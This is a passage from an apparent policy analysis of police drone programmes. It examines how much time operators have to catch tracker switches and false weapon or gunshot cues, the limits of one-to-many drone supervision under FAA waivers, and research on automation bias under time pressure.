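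Operators have less time to prevent take-off. Drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). If a programme launched drones automatically at that speed, an operator would have at most 20 seconds to stop the launch, but could still recall the drone afterwards.

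After the drone arrives, the operator has until officers get there to correct a first impression. That interval varies a lot. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the former officer who started the programme in Pearland, Texas, says its drones arrive three to six minutes before officers. Skydio says the drones in Redmond are 48% faster than officers, which puts the officers' average response time at about 170 seconds if drones take 48% less time, or 130 seconds if "faster" refers to speed. On those figures, Redmond's drones arrive an average of only 40 to 80 seconds before officers.

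On many calls, the drone does not arrive before officers. According to slides from the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department, its drones arrive before patrol units nearly 70% of the time, so officers arrive first or at the same time on roughly three calls in ten. Chula Vista's share is similar. Coptrz, a drone dealer, reports that the city's drones arrived first on 17,170 of more than 25,000 missions, in an average of 97 seconds. That average covers only the flights that arrived before officers, so it probably leaves out many of the slowest and doesn't represent the whole programme.

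Arriving early also doesn't give more time to correct an error that happens late. If a drone has been overhead for four minutes and its tracker switches to a bystander just as officers are about to make an arrest, there are only a few seconds to correct the mistake. The same is true of a mistaken report of a gun once officers are facing the person.

### Video and control delay

Delay in the connection between drone and operator usually takes up little of the time available to stop a wrong action. The closest published measurements come from other drones and from remotely operated cars. *ReDrone5G* (Mehmood, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a camera drone flown over a commercial 5G network in Türkiye. Video delay averaged 77.5 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 105 and a 99th percentile of 118. A command and its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds on average and 175 at the 99th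 percentile. But the drone never flew more than 100 metres away, and the video figures don't cover the full path from lens to screen.

Two tests of remote driving measured video delay with the camera and screen included. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), engineers filmed two clocks side by side, one shown through the video link, and found an average delay of 202 milliseconds over 100 measurements, with a standard deviation of 32. In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), tests with a flashing light and a sensor on the monitor found delays of mostly 150 to 160 milliseconds, to which a 5G network would add about 20. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its driverless cars and remote staff in the US, and 250 for staff abroad.

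On a good connection, video and command together take roughly 0.3 seconds. Police drones fly much farther than 100 metres and sometimes behind tall buildings, where the picture may freeze for longer. An average from a short test flight can't show how often that happens. There is also no agreed limit on delay. After questioning seven driverless car companies in 2026, Senator Markey's office concluded that they were deciding for themselves how much delay was unsafe. A police department would have to measure its own link across the whole city and keep the worst readings as well as the typical ones.

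At 45 mph, a drone covers about 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, 10 metres in half a second and 140 metres in 7 seconds. The engineers who measured the 202-millisecond delay considered it safe for remote driving only below 20 km/h, about 12 mph. A drone has more empty space around it than a car, but 4 metres could still matter to a pilot trying to avoid a helicopter. When the drone is hovering over a suspect, its own speed hardly matters, but a patrol car at 45 mph also covers 140 metres in 7 seconds, which could bring officers from the next block to the wrong man.

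### How quickly people take back control

Most of the evidence on human response times comes from automated cars. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until an alarm signals the driver to take over, and researchers time the first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* describes a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, who asked 26 drivers to take over at random moments when there was no emergency.

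Studies of drone control stations are a closer match to police work. Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance*, put 15 pilots at a simulated station, with 15 aircraft on conflicting paths in each 45-minute session. Some pilots got a full warning with a red symbol and a spoken instruction to manoeuvre, while others got only a lower-level caution. Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, tried to make the alerts less expected. He kept 32 pilots busy with a camera search for forest fires, and only two aircraft in each flight required them to manoeuvre.

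| Study | Task | Average response | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, pooled experiments | Drivers taking over after a request | 2.72 s | Averages for different conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 s |
| Liang and colleagues, manufacturers' records | 1,143 takeovers in real cars | 1.14 s | Manufacturers' averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 s |
| Eriksson and Stanton | Simulated driving at 70 mph, no emergency | Not reported in The Engineer | Individual times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 s |
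| Monk and colleagues | Drone pilots facing urgent conflicts | 8.06 s with full warning, 12.64 s with caution only | Standard deviations of roughly 3 and 4 s, estimated from the standard errors |
| Williams | Drone pilots busy with a camera search | 20.96 s with sound, 39.93 s without | Longest recorded time 66.64 s; pilots missed 5 of 64 alerts |

The first row understates how much individual drivers differ. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which uses the same data, shows that 0.69 and 19.79 seconds are averages for groups of drivers, so some drivers must have taken longer than 19.79 seconds.

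The response times also have different endpoints. For drivers, timing ends at the first deliberate input. Monk and colleagues' pilots made their first input after 3.05 seconds with a full warning, but needed another 5 seconds to enter a new course and send it. Williams measured the time until the aircraft began to turn, which usually included a radio conversation with air traffic control. An operator who only has to click "stop" would be quicker than either group of pilots, but one who has to find a gap on a busy radio channel might not be.

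People also respond faster when a situation is urgent. Fern and colleagues' pilots, whose alerts could appear 110 seconds before the closest approach, took about 19 seconds to begin an input, compared with 3 seconds in Monk and colleagues' urgent conflicts. Liang and colleagues report that drivers also generally take longer to respond when they have more time. A department therefore can't assume that response times from a relaxed training exercise will hold during an arrest, when responses may be faster but worse.

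The biggest obstacle to applying these figures to a police operator is that an alarm told the drivers to take over, and a police operator may not get one. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), a paper on failures that give no warning, notes that most design research still focuses on takeover requests, which alert the driver to take control. It cites an experiment in which distracted drivers responded more slowly and left their lane more often after a silent failure. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes another experiment, in which 75% of participants failed to keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning.

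Drivers have one obvious job, to keep the car on the road and away from other cars. An operator whose tracker has switched can only compare the man now being followed with a memory of the previous one. The operator's hands may already be on the controls, which saves some time, but noticing and comparing will probably take longer than they do for a driver responding to an alarm. The 2.72-second average is therefore too optimistic for an unmarked tracker switch. The times for Williams's pilots are a better guide to divided attention, but they are too long for a simple click. No study in the table measured how long people take to recognise that the software is following the wrong person.

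Asking someone else first can also use up the time available. Pilots in Monk and colleagues' caution-only group contacted air traffic control before manoeuvring in 76% of urgent conflicts, and these cases accounted for 39 of the 43 times they let another aircraft get too close. Pilots given the full warning called first only 12% of the time. A police operator who wants a supervisor's agreement before correcting a report could run out of time in the same way, even after spotting the error promptly.

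### A 12-second example

Suppose a tracker switches from a suspect to a bystander 12 seconds before officers reach the bystander. All times here are assumed. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice something odd, 4 to compare the two people and 1 to correct the error, and the link adds half a second. There is no separate time for deciding because the operator acts as soon as the comparison is finished.

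| Part | Attentive operator | Slower operator | Operator who looks at the map for the first 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link delay | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Noticing | 2 s | 4 s | 7 s |
| Comparing and deciding | 4 s | 7 s | 4 s |
| Acting | 1 s | 2 s | 1 s |
| Total | 7.5 s | 13.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Margin | 4.5 s | −1.5 s | −0.5 s |

The slower operator misses the window by taking only a few extra seconds at each human step, which isn't negligent. The third operator is as quick as the first once they look back at the video, but by then it is too late. The third operator's times are also optimistic, because they assume the operator can still see that something is wrong five seconds after the switch. If the only clue was the moment when the two men crossed, the operator may never notice the mistake, however much time they have. Dealing with another drone would have the same effect as looking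 at the map.

One second is also an optimistic estimate for acting. The operator might be able to drop the track with a click in that time, but that doesn't stop officers who are already running towards the bystander. If it takes 5 seconds for the operator to say "wrong man, stop" and for the officers to react, the attentive operator has only half a second to spare. If the officers were a minute away, the slower operator would have 46.5 seconds to spare, though the real suspect might be well out of the camera's view by then.

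### Why the slowest tenth matters

A department that looks only at its operators' average margin in this exercise could miss corrections that come too late, because time left over in one trial can't be used in another. Suppose it runs ten trials with a 12-second window. Nine responses take 6.5 seconds and one takes 16.5. The average is 7.5 seconds, as in the example, which leaves an average margin of 4.5 seconds. But in the slowest trial, the officers reach the bystander 4.5 seconds before the correction arrives.

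Response times tend to be lopsided, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton criticise designers for relying on means and medians. More useful figures for a police department are the time within which 90% of responses are complete and the number of responses that came too late. The department should calculate the margin separately for each incident, because short windows and slow responses may well occur together. For example, a foot chase through a crowd leaves less time to correct a mistake and gives the operator more to look at.

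Average response times must include missed errors, which are easy to leave out because a response that never happened has no duration. Williams assigned 67 seconds, slightly more than his longest recorded time, to each of the five alerts that pilots never noticed. All five came when the alert had no sound and no warning box in the pilot's main field of view. Pilots had only 16 encounters under those conditions, so they missed nearly a third. An average of only the 11 completed responses would have left out these misses, which are the most important result.

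Drills also need to surprise operators. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulated car that heads towards a motorcycle without any alarm. The motorcycle's position varies between trials so that participants can't learn where to look. A police drill could include a tracker switch in a simulated chase. However, the car experiment includes a failure in every automated trial and tells participants beforehand that the system may make mistakes, which probably keeps them more watchful than an operator on an ordinary night shift. A department would get more realistic times by including switches only rarely, among long stretches of correct tracking.

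Testing is slow because it takes many drills to learn much about the slowest tenth of responses, which in 20 drills is only two responses. Even if operators corrected every planted error in time, the department would need about 30 drills before it could say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in ten corrections would come too late under the same conditions.

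## One operator supervising several drones

A second drone can draw an operator's eyes away, just as the map did in the 12-second example. Some police departments now let one person supervise up to four drones at once, which is called one-to-many operation. Its main attraction is that a department needs fewer people. Las Vegas has 38 drones in docks across the city and typically four people per shift to fly them.

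### Permission to fly four at once

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department received federal approval in September 2025 for one operator to supervise up to four Skydio drones. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026), a Skydio announcement, reports that in March 2026 the FAA created a streamlined process for other public safety agencies and approved 12 more. The 12 include the police departments of San Francisco, Omaha, Redmond and Brookhaven, and the New York Police Department, whose drone policy sets no limit on drones per pilot.

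Las Vegas got its waiver under Part 107, the general rules for small drones, which otherwise forbid flying several at once. The 12 newer approvals fall under Part 91, like the waivers that most police drone programmes already have. According to Skydio's *Episode 8* (2026), a webinar for police agencies, a department applies by emailing the FAA four documents, two of which it signs. Skydio supplies the others, including one that answers the FAA's standard questions about how the system controls several drones, stops them hitting each other and keeps them in the intended area. So the case that one person can safely supervise four drones comes largely from the company that sells them, although someone at the department has to accept responsibility for it.

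The FAA does consider workload. In Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, FAA official John Meehan says applicants must show that going from one drone to three doesn't make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, and that the operator's communication and situational awareness hold up as the work increases. The agency judges each system separately and typically allows about four drones per operator. Skydio's announcement omitted each waiver's specific conditions, as DroneXL (2026) noted, so outsiders can't use it to check how the FAA tested an operator's attention.

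### Why the 20-drone waiver is not for police calls

In July 2026, the FAA issued Skydio a waiver for a much larger number of drones, up to 20 per pilot. The conditions in the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) rule out ordinary police response. Pilots must plan routes before the flight, which police can't do for an emergency whose location they don't yet know. The routes must also stay within the property lines of the site, a controlled-access area or a right of way. The drones follow these routes automatically, though a pilot may fly by hand when necessary. These conditions suit a power company inspecting its substations.

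The waiver also prohibits sustained flight, including hovering and loitering, over moving vehicles or people who aren't part of the operation. Police drones do this when they hover over a suspect or follow a car, so the waiver doesn't show that one person can supervise 20 drones doing police work.

Its safeguards still show what the FAA asks for when one person supervises many aircraft. Even with all of them in place, a police drone's tracking software could switch to the wrong man.

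| Safeguard in the waiver | Problem it addresses | Effect when the software follows the wrong man |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for degraded performance, a lost control link, a crossed boundary or an intrusion | The pilot may not notice that a flight is going wrong | No alert, because the drone is flying normally |
| Geofences, which are digital boundaries around the flight area | A drone may stray | None if both men are inside the boundary |
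| Automated emergency actions, such as returning home, descending or holding position | The pilot may not respond in time | None, so the drone keeps following him |
| Training in the drone's limits, programming, emergencies, air traffic and crew coordination, with a test of flying skills | The pilot may mishandle the aircraft | None of the listed topics covers comparing or identifying people on video |

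The waiver also requires a parachute, a separate system for ending a flight if the main controls fail, and precautions to stop one drone's failure from affecting the others. These are sensible requirements from an aviation regulator, whose job is to prevent collisions and injuries. None of the waiver's 29 provisions covers judging what people on camera are doing, so a police department has to set and test its own standard for that.

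When something goes wrong with the aircraft, the default action is usually safe. A drone that loses its link, for example, can fly home even if the pilot doesn't respond. But a drone that is tracking the wrong man will keep showing him to officers unless someone intervenes.

### What the permanent rule may require

The FAA is also writing a permanent rule, known as Part 108, for flights beyond the operator's sight. It sent the final text for White House review on 10 July 2026, but the contents were not public, according to Harrison (2026) in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. For now, the best guide is the FAA's August 2025 proposal, though the final text may differ.

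The proposal would create a job called flight coordinator. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary for safety. They wouldn't need a federal pilot certificate, which police operators need now, but Nilsson (2025) notes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that they would need training. Nilsson adds that no coordinator could have more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge each proposal to fly several drones individually.

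In comments summarised by DLA Piper (2025), drone companies objected that the proposal would leave people too little control because coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drone directly. That could matter at a police scene, where an operator may want to move a drone a few metres by hand to see behind a van.

Part 108 might not apply to most police drones straight away. According to Nilsson's summary, it exempts flights under Part 91 and Part 107, but Nilsson expects agencies with waivers to move to the new rule as those waivers expire. The proposal would also require agencies to record each flight's time, path, purpose and assigned staff. The better police flight logs already include most of this information.

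### Estimating how many drones one person can handle

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described fan-out, a simple estimate of how many robots one person can keep working at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can keep working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then needs to get it ready to be left alone again.

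fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ interaction time)

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Fan-out is 1 + 60/20, or 4. While one drone works alone, the operator has time to deal with three others.

This assumes every drone gets attention the moment it needs it. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems, and her colleagues added the time a vehicle spends waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or needs a moment to remember what the drone was doing.

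fan-out = 1 + (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time))

If each drone in the example waits an average of 20 seconds, fan-out falls to 1 + 60/40, or 2.5. In practice that means two drones, half the original estimate. In a 2008 paper, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including waiting time lowered their estimates by as much as 67%, and that the main cause of delay was operators' loss of awareness. Waiting time also tends to grow as drones are added, so a department can't assume that the time it measures with two drones will be the same with four.

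Neglect time is the hardest number to choose for a police drone because it depends on what counts as working acceptably. A drone flying home to its dock may need no attention for minutes. When the same drone follows a man through a crowd, its camera may switch to someone else while the drone keeps flying perfectly, so its neglect time is perhaps 2 seconds. If each interaction takes 20 seconds, fan-out is 1.1 even with no waiting, which is too low for the operator to supervise a second drone. A limit of four drones per operator might be reasonable when all four are flying home, but far too high when even two are following people on foot.

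Fan-out is also an average, and a manageable average workload can still leave the operator looking elsewhere at the wrong moment.

### The 12-second example with a second drone

The attentive operator in the 12-second example needs 7.5 seconds to correct a wrong track, which leaves a time margin of 4.5 seconds. Suppose a second drone alternately keeps the operator busy for 10 seconds and leaves them free for 10 seconds.

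If the error appears on the screen during a busy spell, the operator won't start to notice it until the spell ends. The correction will be too late if more than 4.5 seconds of the spell remain when the error appears, which is the case for the first 5.5 seconds of each 10-second spell, or 55% of it. Half of all errors appear during busy spells, so the operator is too late to correct 27.5% of all errors, all of which the same operator would have corrected in time with one drone.

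The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at any moment and that the operator always finishes checking the second drone before returning to the first. It also assumes that the operator resumes watching the first drone immediately and can still spot the error after looking back. Changing some of these assumptions changes the result a lot.

| Situation | Margin | Too late if the error appears in a busy spell | Too late overall |
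|---|---|---|---|
| 10-second busy spells | 4.5 s | 55% | 27.5% |
| The same, with 2 seconds to remember the first scene | 2.5 s | 75% | 37.5% |
| The same as the first row, but officers need a radio warning | 0.5 s | 95% | 47.5% |
| 4-second busy and free spells | 4.5 s | 0% | 0% |
| 60-second busy and free spells | 4.5 s | 92.5% | about 46% |

The operator is busy half the time in every row, so a department can't judge the risk from total workload alone. Short glances at a second drone may do no harm, but a minute spent flying it could hide almost any error that begins during that minute. The zero in the fourth row is fragile because it depends on the operator finishing each check of the first drone, even if the second needs attention again.

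Real operators may not always finish a check. If the operator in the 10-second case drops an unfinished check whenever the second drone's turn comes, 62.5% of corrections come too late. A check takes 7 seconds of attention, so even an error that appears in a free spell is corrected in time only if it appears in the first 3 seconds of that spell.

These percentages apply only while both drones need attention and only to errors with a 12-second window. An operator who has two minutes to reverse a needless launch could still do so after a 10-second distraction. The spells are also invented. A department could measure real ones by recording, second by second, which video the operator is looking at, or at least which drone they are controlling.

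### Whether automated flight frees attention

Skydio says a second drone should take up much less than half of an operator's time. In *Multi-Drone Operations*, Charlton argues that software has to handle routine flying so that the operator can focus on the incident. The operator can pause every drone, bring them all down or send them all home with one click. Charlton rejects having one person fly several drones by hand, and says that permission to supervise several drones isn't enough without clear rules on when to do it.

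This argument is plausible for a drone returning home. An operator steering it between buildings could hardly watch a suspect at the same time, so automating the return removes a distraction.

Charlton supports the argument by citing more than 4,500 "automated deconfliction events" during live operations up to February 2026, with no reported failures. Deconfliction means keeping drones from hitting each other. Clark explains in *Cloud-Coordinated, Collision-Free* that each drone in Skydio's system sends its position to the company's servers, which rank nearby drones by priority. All but the highest-ranked drone then pause until the conflict is over.

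Clark defines an event as a situation in which drones could collide within a few seconds if they flew directly at each other, so an event does not necessarily mean that two drones were about to crash. Most events happen during take-off and landing near groups of docks, where drones may be parked six feet apart. Clark gives a later total of more than 10,000 events, or about one for every 3.5 hours of flight.

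The figure is decent evidence that the system handles a common traffic problem without the operator's help. If each event were an independent test and Skydio knew of every failure, zero failures in 4,500 events would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,500, with 95% confidence. But many of those drones would have missed each other anyway, so a failure might go unnoticed. The system also covers only Skydio drones, so it doesn't protect against collisions with helicopters or other makers' aircraft.

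Even perfect deconfliction wouldn't show that operators use the freed attention to catch mistakes on camera, because deconfliction events don't include wrong tracks or misread objects. The system can also interrupt the view when it pauses a drone, for a median of just under five seconds. A drone following a runner might lose him in that time.

Departments may also use the freed attention to run shifts with fewer operators. In its webinar, Skydio modelled a mid-sized city with 18 drones and estimated that one-to-many operation would cut the average number of operators on duty from three to two. If the number of calls stayed the same, each remaining operator would handle 50% more of them. Even if the software made each flight easier, operators might have no more time to study each video.

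A fair test of Skydio's claim would give the same operators simulated incidents with one, two and four drones, plant a few wrong tracks and false reports, and count how many of these errors the operators correct in time. Skydio already offers departments a simulator for practising with several drones, so the equipment for much of this test exists.

### What Las Vegas operators report

Joseph Russie, a lead pilot in Las Vegas, gives the most detailed account so far in Skydio's *Inside LVMPD's Multi-drone DFR Operations* (2026). He is an enthusiast who wants 100 docks and 150 pilots, and he was a guest of the manufacturer, so his remarks about the limits of one pilot operating several drones are probably more informative than his praise.

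Russie says the biggest misunderstanding is that one person can fly several drones to several calls. He says an operator can't watch four screens and give four sets of updates, and someone watching a house in case a suspect runs out of the back "can't break that focus." When he flies more than one drone, it is mostly to replace one that is low on battery. He sends a second drone to the same scene, gets its camera on the target, and only then sends the first one home. He also launches a drone to a new call while another is returning from the last one.

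Skydio says most overlaps between drones last only a minute or two. For comparison, the average Las Vegas flight in 2025 lasted about 14 minutes, based on totals in the department's slides. During battery relief, both cameras end up pointing at the same scene, so a glance at the second video may still show the suspect. Battery relief is therefore much safer than the alternating spells in the example, though the operator still has to make the handover at a quiet moment. It may also improve oversight, because a single drone would have to leave when its battery ran out.

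Sujoy Banerjee, a product director at Skydio, says in the webinar that some agencies have gone further and begun handling two calls at once. He advises against chasing two stolen cars, but suggests an operator could keep one drone on a house with a suspect inside while another goes to a call about a weapon. That is very close to the task Russie says an operator can't look away from.

Russie's position is more convincing for this task because officers rely on the drone's view. In Las Vegas, they sometimes pull back from the rear of a house for their own safety and count on the drone to cover it. If the suspect comes out while the operator is watching the other call, the officers may have only seconds of warning, or none. Watching an empty car park after a fight would be a better second job, since a late report there is less likely to put anyone in immediate danger.

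The number of calls puts pressure on pilots to supervise more drones. According to Banerjee, Las Vegas pilots at first thought they would rarely need several drones. They changed their minds after night shifts in which two pilots, or one if somebody was ill, covered more than 30 docks. By May 2026 the department was flying more than 2,000 missions a month, and Russie said some civilian pilots were getting "a little stressed out and worn down". He expected eight new hires, but the department also planned to extend its hours through the whole night.

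In a car chase, Russie may send one drone after the car and two more to the streets where it might turn. He says he could control all three, but that means "taking your eyes away from your target." So if the driver gets out and runs, he usually asks other pilots to take over the extra drones. He can do this only if another pilot is free, and he says all four on the shift are sometimes already working calls.

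## Why operators accept wrong alerts and detections

An operator who turns back to one drone's video after half a minute with another has to catch up fast. The quickest way is to start from the software's marks, such as a box around a man, the words "person detected" or a gunshot icon on the map. These marks are usually right, but when one is wrong, people often accept it even with evidence of the mistake on the screen.

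### Two kinds of error

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a false cue, as when software labels a man's phone as a weapon and the operator radios that he has a gun. An omission error is missing something because the software didn't flag it. If the software outlines two people in a back garden, the operator may overlook a third under the porch.

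A tracker that switches to the wrong man makes both errors more likely, because nothing prompts the operator to check and the box on the screen suggests that the software is still following the right person.

An operator has minutes to recall a drone launched on a false alert, but only seconds to correct a false weapon label once officers face the person labeled as armed. The time to correct a missed alert or detection is harder to measure, because nothing on the screen changes and the operator may never start checking.

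People act on false alerts even when they could have found out that the alerts were wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes three ways this happens. In drone work, one operator may read the label "weapon" and never zoom in. Another may zoom in, notice the lit screen of a phone in the man's hand and explain it away. A third may look straight at the phone and still see a gun. A rule that operators must zoom in before reporting a weapon would help the first operator, but probably not the third.

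Complacency is a related problem, in which an operator stops watching closely because the system has been working well. It overlaps with automation bias because both can cause omission errors, but an operator with automation bias may be watching closely and still defer to the system's cue.

Relying on a tracker is reasonable if it keeps hold of the right man 99 times in 100 and an operator following him by eye would manage 90, even though the tracker will sometimes fail. Reliance becomes bias when evidence against the cue was available, there was time to use it, and the operator would have judged correctly without the cue. Showing this requires a comparison with people doing the same task unaided, because one wrong arrest can't establish all three conditions.

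### From cockpits to drone video

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier made that comparison in the late 1990s, with aircraft cockpits in mind. They and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, while the other half had only the instruments (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999).

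Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, says that people with the computer aid performed modestly better than people without it on events where the aid made no error, but that the aid's failures hurt their performance. The report also rules out general complacency as the cause of the omission errors, because people without the aid faced the same events and didn't miss them in the same way.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, which suggests that the students' errors were not simply due to inexperience. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

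Mosier and colleagues report that some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. The pilots had expected those cues to accompany the event. A drone operator who sincerely recalls seeing a gun might be making the same mistake, so the recording is better evidence than the operator's memory.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of such work and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. Mary Cummings had warned in 2004 that decision aids can't be perfectly reliable in time-critical work such as military command, because conditions change too quickly. She argued that people should therefore take an active part in decisions instead of standing by to veto the machine.

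These findings are old, and today's image recognition is far better than a 1990s cockpit monitor. Better software makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting the ones that remain. The most relevant test with drones is reported in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021). Participants watched 90-second recordings of a control screen for several search-and-rescue drones. In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. Of seven participants with drone experience, including licensed pilots, developers and researchers, five accepted that someone was there.

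The researchers also recruited 78 online workers without drone experience and asked them what was happening. Those who watched the false detection got 23% of the mission's status right, against 62.5% for those who watched a drone correctly report mist. Part of that gap is probably because identifying a small object from the air is harder than noticing mist, and ten comments about the false detection complained of this difficulty. Even so, most people who watched the false detection thought of checking, since 81% said they had looked at the drone's video or wanted to.

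The online workers checked less when more was happening. When two drones reported something at once, only about 20% of the workers looked at both videos. Longer explanations from the software didn't help. With a detailed explanation, 48% understood both events, compared with 64% with a short one. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made the bias worse, but the study can't show this because everyone in it received an explanation.

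The newest concern is that people gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving after hundreds of approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out long tasks on a computer and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The paper bases its argument on other people's research, much of it about programmers, and does not test police work. But an operator who clicks to accept gunshot alerts throughout a night shift is doing a similar task.

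### Whether time pressure makes it worse

It seems obvious that hurried people would lean harder on the software. Experiments support this only in part.

The psychologist Stephen Rice and his colleagues reported the effect in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In a follow-up closer to police work, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated detector, and varied both the time allowed and the detector's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the detector more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

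Two experiments that Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey published in 2022 are evidence on the other side. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. When the software gave its advice first, the shorter limit reduced accuracy as much with the aid as without it. When the advice came after participants had inspected the bag, the shorter limit reduced accuracy only for those without the aid. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites these experiments as a case of hurried people relying on automation less, although their main results measure accuracy, not how much people relied on the aid.

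An earlier luggage experiment helps explain the conflict. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds per bag and found no sign that the hurried group depended more on the aid. They point out that Rice's participants were under much stronger time pressure. Their aid was also right only 85% of the time, while participants scored 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it. People who can outperform an aid have good reason not to follow it, however little time they have.

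Time pressure seems to increase people's reliance on an aid when they have little chance to look for themselves and the aid appears to be better than they are. This is a plausible reading of the two sets of results, but no single experiment has varied the time limit, the difficulty of the task and the quality of the aid together.

The same luggage study gives more reason to worry about omission errors, because participants with the aid searched less of each harmless bag before declaring it safe. Time pressure also reduced accuracy more on bags that held a weapon (9.4 percentage points) than on harmless ones (4 points). A drone operator who sees no weapon label and has five seconds to look may likewise stop searching too soon.

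Relying on software more also does not necessarily mean accepting more of its mistakes. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matching missiles to missions used the software more often when time was short, but did not significantly change how they approached the problem. Testing whether time pressure worsens the bias requires measuring how often people accept wrong advice, as two recent experiments did.

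*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 members of the public saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and could change their own. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the participants knew this. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look.

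The experiment had too little data to show whether they also accepted more errors. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its answer cut participants' accuracy by 44% in the 2-second condition, 45% in the 5-second condition and 31% in the 10-second condition. The larger drops at the two shorter time limits fit the theory, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and each participant saw only two wrong answers per time limit.

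Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an automation bias error whenever a specialist's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, and the second was on the wrong side, as the AI's was.

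That happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, split evenly between the 280 made with the countdown and the 280 made without it. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases on each side and a wide spread in both, chance could easily produce such a gap. There is better evidence that experts gave the AI more weight when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

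The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It counts all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, especially on images near the threshold. The AI also reduced the average error under the countdown from 15.3 points to 12.2.

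Rice's simulated drone search is the closest match to a police operator seeing a false "weapon" or "person" label. The face experiment is the closest match to a tracker switching to another man, because its participants, like the operator, had to compare two people and answer after the pictures had gone. Both studies suggest that people rely more on automation under pressure, though neither involved a live chase or officers waiting for the answer.

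Time pressure is a problem for a police department however this dispute is settled. Even if operators accept the same share of wrong cues when hurried as when they have more time, they have less chance to reverse those decisions.

### Gunshot alerts as a weak cue

Operators usually have to decide whether to believe a gunshot alert without having heard the sound themselves. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones around a city to pick up bangs and estimate where they came from. An employee at the company's review centre then listens to the recording and either dismisses it or passes it to the police. In New York, the average time from the sound to the alert was 43 seconds. By the time a drone operator sees the alert, both the software and a trained listener have classified the sound as gunfire.

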